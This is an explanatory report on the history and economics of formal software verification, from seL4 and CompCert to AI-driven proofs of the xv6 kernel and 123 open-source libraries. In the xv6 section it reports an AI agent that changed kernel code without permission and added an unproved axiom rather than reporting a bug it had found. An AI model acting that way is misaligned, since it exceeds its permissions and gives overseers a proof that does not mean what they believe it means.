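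The POSIX standard of 1988 fixed the operations that Unix programs use on files, but it specifies little about crashes. FSCQ, the first file system with a machine-checked proof of crash safety, therefore needed a new logic. Its developers used the logic to specify what holds before and after each function, and what must be on the disk if the power fails at any moment in between. They published FSCQ in 2015, 27 years after POSIX and 41 years after the first widely read description of Unix in 1974. FSCQ handled one operation at a time. Ringer and colleagues describe a more efficient successor, DFSCQ, from 2017, and counting to that date instead would add two years.

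### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact, low-level language that lets browsers run programs written in languages such as C at close to full speed. It reached the major browsers in 2017. *Whose baseline compiler is it anyway?* (2023) calls it the first major language whose designers used formal specification and verification from the start.

By 2018 a proof assistant had checked WebAssembly's semantics and its type soundness, meaning that a program accepted by the language's checker never reaches a state the semantics leaves undefined. *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly* (2018) reports that the group maintaining the language also required a formal specification for every addition. Writing these specifications by hand was laborious, so researchers built a tool that generates the formal rules and the readable text from one source. *Wasm SpecTec* (2023) reports that the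 tool covered all of WebAssembly 2.0 except one group of instructions, and that the resulting semantics passed all 23,778 applicable official tests.

A verified implementation of WebAssembly took longer. *WebAssembly and Security*, a review from July 2024, lists a verified interpreter called WasmRef-Isabelle, so the lag is at most seven years. Counting this interpreter as a verified implementation is generous, because it is used to test other implementations, and browsers run WebAssembly through unverified compilers.

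### The verified systems together

The table gives the later starting year first and the earlier one, if there is one, in brackets.

| System | Interface settled | First verification | Routine verification | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point hardware | 1985 | 1999 | From 1999 | 14 |
| POSIX file system | 1988 (1974) | 2015 | No | 27 (41) |
| C compiler | 1989 (1973) | 2006 | No | 17 (33) |
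| L4-style microkernel | 1993 (1970) | 2009 | No | 16 (39) |
| Standard ML compiler | 1997 (1990) | 2014 | No | 17 (24) |
| Paxos library | 1998 (1989) | 2015 | No | 17 (26) |
| P-256 code | 2000 | 2019 | Partly | 19 |
| TLS implementation | 2008 (1999) | 2013 | No | 5 (14) |
| Raft implementation | 2014 | 2016 | No | 2 |
| Curve25519 code | 2016 (2006) | 2017 | Partly | 1 (11) |
| WebAssembly implementation | 2017 | By 2024 | No | At most 7 |
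| ML-KEM code | 2024 | 2024 | Nearly | 0 |

Verification has clearly become routine only for floating-point hardware. Some of the most widely used cryptographic libraries include verified code, but others don't. Verified versions of the remaining systems exist, but most producers still ship unverified ones.

### Systems still waiting

A system that is still unverified when the record ends is a censored case. Its final lag is unknown, but it is at least as long as the wait so far.

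| System | Start of the wait | Minimum wait to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | HTML5, 2014 (HTML 4, 1997) | 12 (29) |
| x86 processors | 64-bit version, 2003 (8086, 1978) | 23 (48) |
| LLVM | First release, 2003 | 23 |
| Linux | Version 1.0, 1994 (first release, 1991) | 32 (35) |
| Large SQL databases | 1992 standard (1986 standard) | 34 (40) |
| GCC | C standard, 1989 (first release, 1987) | 37 (39) |

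GCC and LLVM are on this list even though C has had a verified compiler, CompCert, since 2006. CompCert is little help to people who depend on a different compiler, so it is reasonable to count the dominant products separately.

Researchers have verified parts of several of these systems. Ringer and colleagues mention a verified browser kernel from 2012, the small component that controls what the rest of the browser may do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich cite a proof for the core of KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Browsers are also hard to place on a timeline because the HTML standard now changes continuously, so one could argue that there is still no proper starting point for counting the years to verification.

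Among the systems never verified, databases have come closest recently. Mature databases still return wrong answers to some queries. *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026) cites a testing project that found 35 logic bugs in five systems, including one in PostgreSQL that was 20 years old. The paper's system uses AI agents to write a query engine together with its proof. The engine ran a standard set of queries 1.27 to 3.4 times as fast as two leading research and open-source engines. However, it supports only part of SQL, the standard database query language. It leaves out recursive queries, among other things, and supports only features for reading data. Large databases also have to handle updates from many users at once, and none has been verified yet.

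### A survival calculation

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Leaving those patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all waits up to t

Here S(t) is the estimated share of systems still unverified after t years. For each waiting time when at least one system was verified, d is the number verified at that time and n is the number still waiting just before it. A censored system counts in n until its record ends, but never counts in d.

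The calculation for the twelve verified and six unverified systems, using the later starting years, is short enough to do by hand:

| Wait t | Still waiting, n | Verified, d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 1 | 17/18 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 17 | 1 | 16/17 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 15/16 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 0.72 |
| 14 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 0.60 |
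| 17 | 10 | 3 | 7/10 | 0.42 |
| 19 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.36 |
| 27 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.27 |

Between years 7 and 14, n falls by two: WebAssembly was verified at year 7, and the record for browsers ends at year 12. The median wait is the point at which S(t) first drops to a half or below, which is 17 years. Other choices give other medians:

| Systems counted | Starting years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
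| Verified only | Later | 15 |
| Verified and unverified | Later | 17 |
| Verified only | Earlier | 16.5 |
| Verified and unverified | Earlier | 26 |
| All, with TLS, Raft and WebAssembly treated as unverified | Later | 19 |

With the later starting years, including the unverified systems adds only two years to the median wait and mainly affects the longest waits. All the systems that have been verified took 27 years or less, but when the calculation includes the unverified ones, 27% of systems are still waiting at that point. With the earlier starting years, including the unverified systems adds almost ten years to the median.

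These figures are weak evidence. Even if the 18 systems were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share still unverified after 17 years would run from about 19% to 66%. The sample isn't random, because researchers chose what to verify, and the list of unverified systems could be much longer. Adding eight more that have gone unverified for over 27 years, such as spreadsheets and word processors, would keep S(t) above one half throughout, so there would be no median time to verification.

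The method also assumes that systems still unverified have the same prospects as those verified after an equally long wait. That is doubtful for Linux, which is thousands of times larger than seL4. The cases also aren't independent, because several projects shared tools and people. The record shows that waits of 14 to 19 years were common for systems whose interfaces settled before 2001, and that some waits last over 30 years. But it can't give a reliable probability for any particular system.

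### Are newer systems verified sooner?

Among the verified systems in the table, those whose interfaces settled before 2001 were verified at least 14 years later, while those whose interfaces settled in 2008 or later were verified within seven years. Part of this difference is inevitable, because a system whose interface settled in 2014 cannot yet have taken more than 12 years to be verified.

It is fairer to compare only the first seven years of each wait. Of the 12 systems whose interfaces settled before 2004, including those never verified, none was verified within seven years. Of the six that settled later, all but browsers were. But using the earlier starting years would move TLS and browsers into the older group and give Curve25519 a wait of 11 years. Newer systems are also more likely to be on the list if somebody has verified them.

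Better tools explain much of the remaining difference. Paxos and Raft solve the same problem and appeared 16 years apart, yet their verified implementations came out within about a year of each other. The proofs for P-256 and Curve25519 were similarly close together. If suitable tools become available for all interfaces at about the same time, older interfaces will have gone unverified for longer simply because they appeared earlier.

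Easier targets probably explain part of the speedup too. The five newer systems verified within seven years include two cryptographic functions with very short specifications, and none is an operating system or an optimising compiler. We therefore can't tell from the table whether a large new system would also be verified quickly.

Planning for verification helped in at least two cases. Verifiers worked on ML-KEM while the standard was still a draft, and WebAssembly's designers supplied a formal semantics, whereas CompCert's developers had to write their own. But Standard ML had a formal definition too, and a verified compiler still took a long time because good tools were lacking.

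*The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that designed a consensus protocol, implemented it and proved a model of it safe in Lean, all in about 24 hours. The proof doesn't cover the running code or show that the servers eventually respond. Nobody depended on the protocol before the proof, so it has no lag to compare with the others.

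The xv6 kernel is stronger evidence that planning may matter less than it used to. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that most earlier verified kernels were designed or redesigned for verification, but they and their AI agents verified xv6 with few changes other than bug fixes.

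## What had to be in place before verification became feasible?

In the late 1970s, the developers of UCLA Secure Unix had funding and a plan to verify their kernel by refinement, but they left most of the code proofs unfinished. Three decades later, seL4's developers took much the same approach and completed their proof. Comparing such cases helps show which conditions mattered. The plausible candidates are a stable specification, a formal semantics, small size, a structure that lets people divide up the proof, mature tools and fast computers, a design made for proof, and someone willing to pay. A specification, a semantics and capable tools were necessary. The other conditions mainly affected how much work a proof took, but for large systems that often determined whether anyone finished.

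### A specification and a semantics

Every verified system had a precise specification by the time its proof was complete, because the proof shows that the system meets that specification, though not all had one at the start. Chip makers could work from the IEEE 754 floating-point standard and cryptographers from short formulas, but the developers of seL4 and the file system FSCQ had to write their own specifications. *KerSpecGen*, a paper on generating kernel specifications with language models, identifies writing specifications as the common bottleneck in kernel verification. Most parts of an x86 core still lack a mathematical specification, and so do browsers.

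Verification could begin before the specification was stable. ML-KEM's verifiers worked from drafts of the standard, and the seL4 team kept correcting its abstract specification during the proof. But every change requires more proof work, so verifiers need to be able to repair proofs faster than the specification changes.

Verification also requires a formal semantics, but a project can write its own, as CompCert did for C. A semantics is not sufficient, since Standard ML had one long before it had a verified compiler. Fisher and colleagues list models of x86, POSIX and browser interfaces among the work that remained in 2017. Such models take a lot of labour to build, but many projects can share them.

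### Better tools and faster computers

Fisher and colleagues led HACMS, a programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. They gave four reasons why verification had become practical:

- Computers had become much faster and had more memory, which helps with searches through very large numbers of possibilities.
- Automatic solvers had improved.
- Researchers could use well-documented tools that others had built, where earlier projects had to invent their own.
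- Critical systems had become too complex for testing alone. Engineers at Amazon Web Services took up model checking because events with odds of one in a million happen there every second.

SAT solvers, which underlie SMT solvers, look for a way to make a formula of true-or-false variables true. Daniel Le Berre and colleagues ran the winners of the annual SAT solver competitions from 2002 to 2011 on one 2011 computer. The best solver from 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems and the best from 2011 needed 40 seconds, so better algorithms had made the solvers about 25 times faster without faster hardware.

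This helps explain Hyperkernel, whose developers left the proofs to a solver, but it explains less about CompCert and seL4, whose developers wrote most of their proofs by hand. Klein, Andronick and colleagues observe in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017) that people guided the proofs of all the major verified systems of the period, because automatic methods could not find such deep proofs alone. Reusable proof libraries probably mattered more for these systems. The seL4 team spent 9 of its 20 person-years on libraries and tools.

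Tools also need skilled users. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* suggests how much skill matters. Two teams verified two methods from a standard Java library that are almost mirror images. One team took about 2.5 person-days and the other about 30.

### Why longer statements need much longer proofs

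Kernel proofs completed by hand covered roughly 10,000 lines of code or fewer, and the attempt on Hyper-V's 100,000 lines failed. But code size is a poor measure of difficulty. Heiser's blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) explains this with a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that the output has the right length and is in order, a function that ignores the values in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. A full specification must also require each number to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. The code of a correct sorting function is the same under both specifications, but the proof for the full one is much longer.

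In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues therefore compared the length of proofs with the size of the statements proved, and found that proof length grows roughly with the square of statement size. The study, detailed in Matichuk's *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018), covered 15,018 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, with more than 215,000 lines of proof, from four parts of the seL4 project and two other projects in a public archive of Isabelle proofs. They measured a statement's size by counting the distinct definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly. A proof's length included the proofs of any lemmas it used.

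A quadratic function of statement size accounted for between 15% and 85% of the variation in proof length, depending on the project. The fit was poor where statements mentioned definitions that their proofs didn't need. For example, "C or not C" has a trivial proof because it is true whatever C means, but if C takes 303 definitions to state, the whole statement has size 305. After Matichuk and colleagues discounted definitions that the proof never used, the curve accounted for 73% to 94% of the variation. However, this correction requires a finished proof, so it can't be used to forecast how long a new proof will be. It may also exaggerate the fit, since longer proofs tend to use more definitions.

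The pattern does not always hold. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Klein and colleagues report that a later study of about 200 articles in the archive found a good quadratic fit for only about 50, although software verification was especially common among those. A simple reason for the pattern in software is that every operation in a system like seL4 has to preserve every invariant.

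The consequence for large systems is severe. Let S be the size of the statement, P the length of the proof and a a constant for the project:

P = aS²

A statement ten times as long needs a proof of length a(10S)², which is 100 times as long. But if verifiers can split the statement into k equal, independent parts, the total is

k · a(S/k)² = aS²/k

With ten parts, the hundredfold increase becomes a tenfold one.

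seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines, and the proof took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. Klein and colleagues found that effort grows in proportion to proof length. At that rate, a specification of 49,000 lines would take about 1,100 person-years. If it consisted of ten independent parts, each the size of seL4's specification, it would take 110. These figures are rough, because the study measured individual lemmas and not whole specifications. Heiser's post adds that the parts would together have a longer specification than the whole, and that someone would have to prove that they work together.

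The constant also differs greatly between projects. The post gives sizes for several verified systems, including SeKVM, a verified core for the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and Ironclad, a set of secure applications from Microsoft. The last column below shows the proof length that the quadratic rule implies for a 1,000-line specification, calculated by dividing each proof's length by the square of its specification's length, both in thousands of lines.

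| System | Specification, lines | Proof, lines | Implied proof for 1,000 lines of specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 6,900 |
| CertiKOS | 1,400 | 95,000 | 48,500 |
| SeKVM | 1,700 | 24,000 | 8,300 |
| Ironclad | 3,500 | 33,000 | 2,700 |

Ironclad's developers used an SMT solver, which helps explain its low figure. But CertiKOS and seL4 both relied on proof assistants, and their figures still differ by a factor of seven. The quadratic rule is therefore a reasonable warning about how effort grows within a project, but a bad way to estimate one project's effort from another's.

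### Splitting the proof

CompCert took about three person-years, far less than seL4. Fisher and colleagues suggest that this is because a compiler's correctness is easy to state and because a compiler divides naturally into passes. The second reason is more convincing than the first, since CompCert's one-line theorem depends on about 4,000 lines of semantics, not much less than seL4's specification. Leroy could prove each pass separately and join the results with a short argument. As Heiser's post explains, a microkernel can't be divided this way, because its designers have already moved everything separable out of it.

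Cryptographic libraries are even easier to divide than compilers. HACL* grew far larger than any verified kernel, but its primitives have largely separate specifications. So a system doesn't have to be small if its proof can be split. Otherwise, it had to be small in practice for people to write the proof by hand.

### The HACMS vehicles

HACMS avoided the problem of size by verifying only the software on which a vehicle's security depended. Its air team worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots or fly by itself. A "red team" of professional attackers first spent six weeks trying to break into the original vehicles, with full access to the source code and documents, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The attackers took over the quadcopter in flight and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they chose.

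The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the aircraft ignored any message that was malformed or not properly authenticated, and that it eventually acted on every valid message that reached it. The red team had another six weeks and failed to break in. This test is little evidence of what proof achieves by itself, because the original quadcopter had no security and the researchers had changed many things at once.

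In the next, more informative test, the researchers put seL4 on the computer that handled communications and ran two separate partitions on it. One held the critical software and the other held Linux with an unverified camera program. This time the red team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

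In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its central computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the conversion. They first moved the existing software into a virtual machine on seL4, then divided it among several isolated components, and then rewrote the most critical ones.

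Failed attacks can't prove that a system is secure, and the HACMS tests excluded radio jamming, physical attacks and hardware faults. The method works only for properties that isolation can enforce. Isolation can stop a camera program from sending commands to the flight computer, but it can't show that the flight software steers well. Within those limits, HACMS showed that people can protect a large system by verifying a small part of it.

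### Design for proof, and someone to pay

Fisher and colleagues concluded that people should not try to verify existing code. Verifiers who work alongside the programmers know what the code is meant to do, and the programmers can choose the version that is easier to prove. Klein and colleagues measured the benefit with Cogent, a restricted programming language whose compiler generates a proof that its C output is correct. Verifying 100 lines of a Cogent file system took about 0.69 person-months, compared with about 1.65 for 100 lines of C in seL4. The comparison may overstate Cogent's advantage, because the team had verified only two of the file system's operations, and a complete proof could have required more invariants.

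Designing a system for proof helps but is not necessary. Intel's engineers verified commercial circuits, the OpenJDK teams verified an existing library, and researchers using AI later verified the xv6 kernel.

Small proofs need little money, but each large one needed a funder. According to Klein and colleagues, verifying seL4 cost less than certifying software to the highest traditional standards, but about five times as much as ordinary good engineering. Intel had a clear reason to pay for verification after the Pentium division error. Most software companies don't, because they rarely have to compensate customers for bugs, and a proof delays the product. Fisher and colleagues think legal liability could change this. Money alone was never enough, though, since Verisoft's project was large but incomplete.

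### The objection that programs keep changing

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program verification was bound to fail. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read its proof, discuss it and use it, and that nobody would do this with the long, dull proof of a program. They also thought such proofs could not keep up with real software. An algorithm such as sorting has a short specification that can last for centuries, but the specification of a working system is long and specific to that system, and it changes daily or even hourly. Their example was the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. They saw no reason to expect verifying a modified program to be easier than verifying the original, or a big proof to be the sum of many small ones.

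At the time, nobody had verified a working system. Leslie Lamport replied that year in a *Letter to the Editor*, and in a later note on the letter he says the paper made excellent observations but rejects its conclusions. He thinks it offered a false choice between ignoring verification and pursuing an unrealistic version that only verification's most naive supporters wanted. HACMS, for example, falls between the two.

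Machine checking largely answers the objection about readers. A proof assistant checks every step, however dull, and after a change it can recheck the old proofs and show which ones fail. De Millo and colleagues predicted that an automatic verifier would never accept a real program, but proof assistants have since accepted correctness proofs for CompCert and seL4.

Verified projects have also coped with change. Intel reused its arithmetic proofs from one processor to the next, and Fiat-Crypto's users can switch to another prime without writing a new proof. The seL4 team has kept extending its proofs to new properties, features and processors. *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* describes a program of about 100 lines that kept changing during its verification. The verifiers found bugs in both the program and its compiler, and had to re-verify the compiled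 code after each fix. The whole effort took seven person-weeks.

Part of the objection still holds. A small change can still require a great deal of work, as seL4's reply capabilities did, and the instability of SMT solvers makes proofs harder to maintain. De Millo and colleagues were also partly right that a big proof is not the sum of small ones. This is true for microkernels, though not for compilers, and the quadratic growth of proofs shows how much it matters.

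De Millo and colleagues' point about peculiar, changing specifications has held up best. The verified systems in the timeline all implement interfaces or protocols that many other programs use, so one proof benefits many people and the specification changes slowly. None resembles the railway payroll, though the nearest exception is CoCon, a conference-management system with verified confidentiality that several full-scale conferences have used. De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that the step from what people want to a formal specification is always informal. No proof has removed that step, as the incorrect specifications for Intel's Core i7 showed.

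### A checklist for a new kind of system

The first three conditions are necessary. The others determine how much the proof will cost.

1. **Specification.** Someone can state mathematically what the system must do, and its users agree that this is what they want.
2. **Semantics.** A mathematical definition of the language or hardware exists, or the project can afford to write one and test it against the real thing.
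3. **Tools.** Existing tools can handle this kind of reasoning, and people who know how to use them are available.
4. **Length.** The full statement is short, counting every definition it depends on. For a system that can't be split, seL4's 4,900 lines is a useful comparison.
5. **Division.** The proof splits into nearly independent parts, or a small verified component can protect people from faults in the rest.
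6. **Rate of change.** Verifiers can repair the proof faster than the specification and code change.
7. **Freedom to redesign.** The developers can simplify the system or choose another language to make the proof easier.
8. **Payment.** Someone who would suffer from a failure will pay for the first proof and for its upkeep.

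## How much have AI provers shortened the work?

The proof of the seL4 kernel, finished in 2009, took about 20 person-years. In 2026 two researchers at MIT, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich, directed AI agents that verified xv6, a kernel of similar size, in 102 days, with less than one person-year of human work. The two proofs differ too much for an exact ratio, but the reduction in human work is large. Almost all of it is in writing proofs, and people still take a long time to decide what to prove.

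### Propose, check and try again

An AI prover is a language model paired with a proof assistant. The model writes a proof, and the proof assistant either accepts it or returns an error message, which the model uses to try again.

Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, where a number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. The model first writes both numbers as 2k and concludes that their sum is 4k. The checker rejects this proof because it covers only pairs of equal numbers. The model then writes the numbers as 2j and 2k, so their sum is 2(j + k), and the checker accepts the proof. The failed attempt only wasted some computing time.

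Now suppose the definition of "even" mistakenly allowed k to be a fraction. Every whole number would then be even; 3, for example, is 2 · 1.5. The theorem is still true under this definition and the checker accepts a proof of it, but it is no longer about even numbers. Further proof attempts won't expose the mistake, because the checker reports no error.

### The xv6 kernel

xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. It is slightly smaller than seL4 but does several things that seL4's designers left out to make their proof easier. It contains a file system and device drivers, runs on several cores at once and allows interrupts while kernel code is running.

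In a paper that appeared in September 2026 and was revised in October, Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the compiled kernel, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate it. They started from the official formal model of RISC-V processors and added models of shared memory, devices and power failures. Their main theorem describes what can appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as a failure to start the program when memory runs out. The theorem also covers several other commands and combinations of them, including writing a file before a reboot and reading it afterwards.

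The model has eight cores, whose steps can interleave in far too many ways to list. The proof therefore uses concurrent separation logic, a set of rules in which each core owns particular pieces of memory that other cores cannot change. A core that takes a lock also takes ownership of the data the lock protects. This lets the prover reason about one core at a time.

The work exposed ten bugs in the xv6 kernel, one in the search program `grep`, and two in the processor model and the tool that translates it. One of the kernel bugs shows how testing can miss an error. RISC-V processors can record which pages of memory a program has used, but the standard requires the kernel to switch this feature on, and xv6 never did. Its developers had tested it only on an emulator that starts with the feature on, so the kernel always worked. The proof had to cover processors that follow the standard, so it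 could not succeed until the researchers fixed the kernel.

The researchers typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words, and many just told an agent to finish a particular proof. The agents ran for 2,153 hours in total, in up to eight sessions at once. These figures are slightly low because about 9% of the records are missing. The researchers paid less than $3,000 for subscriptions and also rented several cloud machines. The subscriptions charge a flat rate, which was probably well below the real cost of the computation. The agents processed 174 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of input, nearly all of it re-read from a cache. Even at ten cents per million tokens, that input would have cost about $17,000.

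Repairing the proofs also took little agent time. Any change to the source code moves addresses throughout the compiled kernel and breaks the proofs that mention them. The researchers moved their proofs to a new version of xv6 26 times. The 25 updates with surviving records used 1.8% of the agents' time in total. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. This is direct evidence against De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's objection about changing programs, but almost all of these repairs were mechanical. Changing an invariant or a specification remained the slowest part of the project, as it had been for seL4.

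### What people still had to do

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were good at writing proofs once the specification was clear, but bad at inventing the concepts that make a specification manageable. For the file system, the agents described every operation in terms of the bytes on the disk. The specifications grew so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. They succeeded only after the researchers made them describe the operations in terms of files and directories.

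Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to its goal. Each time, the researchers decided that they had not fully understood the problem themselves, so they discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each. Reviews by other agents helped with one of the hardest proofs. The agent working on it had made no progress for two days, but after about ten rounds of review over a few hours, it finished the proof in about two more hours.

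In another case, the proof was impossible because the kernel had a bug. The kernel marked a deleted file's record as free too early, so a new file could take the record while the old file was still in use. The agent changed the kernel's code on one attempt and added an unproved axiom on another, instead of reporting the bug. The researchers noticed the changed code because the agent had no permission to put it in the official version. They caught the axiom because their system automatically listed every axiom the main theorem depended on.

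The finished theorem has limits as well. It rules out wrong output but does not guarantee any output, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. The researchers had to run xv6 to confirm that it responds. They also did not prove non-interference, a confidentiality property like the one seL4's developers proved in 2013. The theorem is about a model of the hardware, in which memory behaves in a more orderly way than the RISC-V standard requires. The researchers compared the model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. The most serious was that the model's disk always completed requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and repaired the proofs.

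### Proofs that 123 libraries do not crash

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, have used AI provers to prove a weaker property of far more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude models proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took Anthropic a few weeks.

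The specifications came from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each library has small test programs, called entry points, that pass it the fuzzer's inputs. Claude proved that 239 of these programs exit normally on every input below 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). No fuzzer could try all of these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

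*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proofs' total length in its title. The project also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026).

These proofs are at the silver level of guarantees, so they do not show that a library's answers are correct. But nobody had to write a separate specification for each library, which made it practical to cover so many. Theorem's *lf-lean* applies the same idea to translating definitions from Rocq into Lean. The specification is always that the translation means the same as the original, so people need to define it only once. Theorem reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification, but a kernel's developers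 should not expect a similar speedup, because they have no ready-made specification. The project with Anthropic did include some stronger results. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

The no-crash proofs also cover RISC-V programs built with musl, a small C library. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with the larger glibc. A proof about one compiled program does not apply to another, even if both come from the same source code.

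*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to close this gap. Before an x86 program built with glibc reaches its own code, it typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as a RISC-V program built with musl. On the processor the team chose, glibc's function for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while musl's has 14 instructions and four jumps.

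The project began in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October the team had a proof covering a small program from launch to exit. The theorem allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, and it assumes a specific processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. The proof shows that AI provers can handle real x86 programs, but the team has not yet shown this for large ones.

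Anyone can check a published proof by running the checker again, which for xv6 takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. The reported savings are harder to check because they come from the people who did the work, and Leip's project is not a replication of Anthropic and Theorem's. But other groups report similar savings. One expert moved CompCert's proofs to Lean in about six weeks, as described above. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that verifying the mathematics in one of the company's papers took only one to two times as long as writing the paper.

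### Lines of proof and years of work

The proof-to-code ratio has risen about tenfold since seL4:

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof development | About 200,000 lines | 1,597,440 lines |
| Proof-to-code ratio | 23 | 240 |
| Human effort | About 20 person-years | Less than 1 person-year |
| What the theorem is about | C source code, one core | Machine code, eight cores |

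The ratios measure different things. Tools generated 331,166 of the lines in the xv6 project, including the processor model and a copy of the compiled kernel. Other parts concern RISC-V in general or the programs that run on the kernel. Only 724,667 lines are specifically about the kernel, which gives a ratio of 109.

Much of the remaining difference comes from how the agents write proofs. Human experts save effort with commands that search for many proof steps at once. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had their agents spell out the steps instead, because that makes the checker run faster. An agent later moved the whole development to Lean, where it was about half as long. Proof length is therefore no longer a good measure of how much work a proof took.

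The xv6 and library projects are more directly comparable, since both used Rocq for proofs about RISC-V machine code. The xv6 kernel needed about 83 lines of proof per instruction. The libraries needed about 33, based on OpenNET's figures of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. A lower figure makes sense, because the libraries' test programs run one step at a time and only have to avoid crashing.

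Person-years need adjusting too, since nearly half of seL4's went into reusable tools. Kaashoek and Zeldovich built their own framework, but they could use the RISC-V model and Iris, a library for concurrent separation logic. Neither existed in 2009, so some of the reduction in work would have been possible without AI. The CertiCoq proof is a better-controlled comparison. The agent took days to prove a compiler pass correct, while a similar pass had taken experts months, but it had the experts' proof as a template.

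### Four problems of scale

Donaldson blames the limited use of formal methods on four problems of scale: the length of proofs, the limits of automatic algorithms, the tools that real software requires, and the difficulty of building teams.

AI has helped most with long proofs. Anthropic reports that in 11 days Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem on paper, but formalising such a long argument by hand would have taken years. Donaldson had never used Lean before he proved a sizeable result with AI, and he thinks the models of late 2025 were a sudden, large improvement. He also complains that people using a proof assistant never know how close they are to finishing. This is still a problem, since the agents working on xv6 spent days on hopeless proofs.

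AI makes automatic methods such as model checking less necessary, although it does not remove the exponential growth that limits them. Developers have often relied on SMT solvers because writing detailed proofs by hand took too much work. If an agent can write the detailed proof, a harmless edit is less likely to break it by making a solver fail.

Most research tools don't support the macros, inline assembly and complicated build systems that real programs use, and academics get little credit for adding that support. Agents can do some of this work. For example, the xv6 agents wrote scripts that regenerated the description of the machine code after each change. Verifying compiled programs also avoids the complications of the source language. This makes the proofs longer, but AI has made long proofs practical.

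Teams can now be much smaller, though they still need experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave each kernel function separate files for its specification and its proof, so that many agents could work at the same time without interfering with each other. But both men had years of experience in verification, including work on the file system FSCQ, and they designed the main abstractions. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early assessment of Anthropic's coding agent, likewise concludes that the agent can complete complex proof steps but needs a human "project manager". Donaldson is now testing how far AI can take formal methods through the Keystone project, which works on verified software for running language models.

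### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

As proofs take less work, mistakes in specifications become a larger share of the remaining risk. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. Researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately false claim to translate into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 · 5 = 45. The tool made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the false claim becomes provable.

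Such mismatches are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, where 89.5% of its statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Models also struggle to specify existing software. In another test, AI-written specifications of real systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. When researchers asked Claude to specify how the data store etcd implements the Raft protocol, it essentially reproduced the specification in the original Raft paper.

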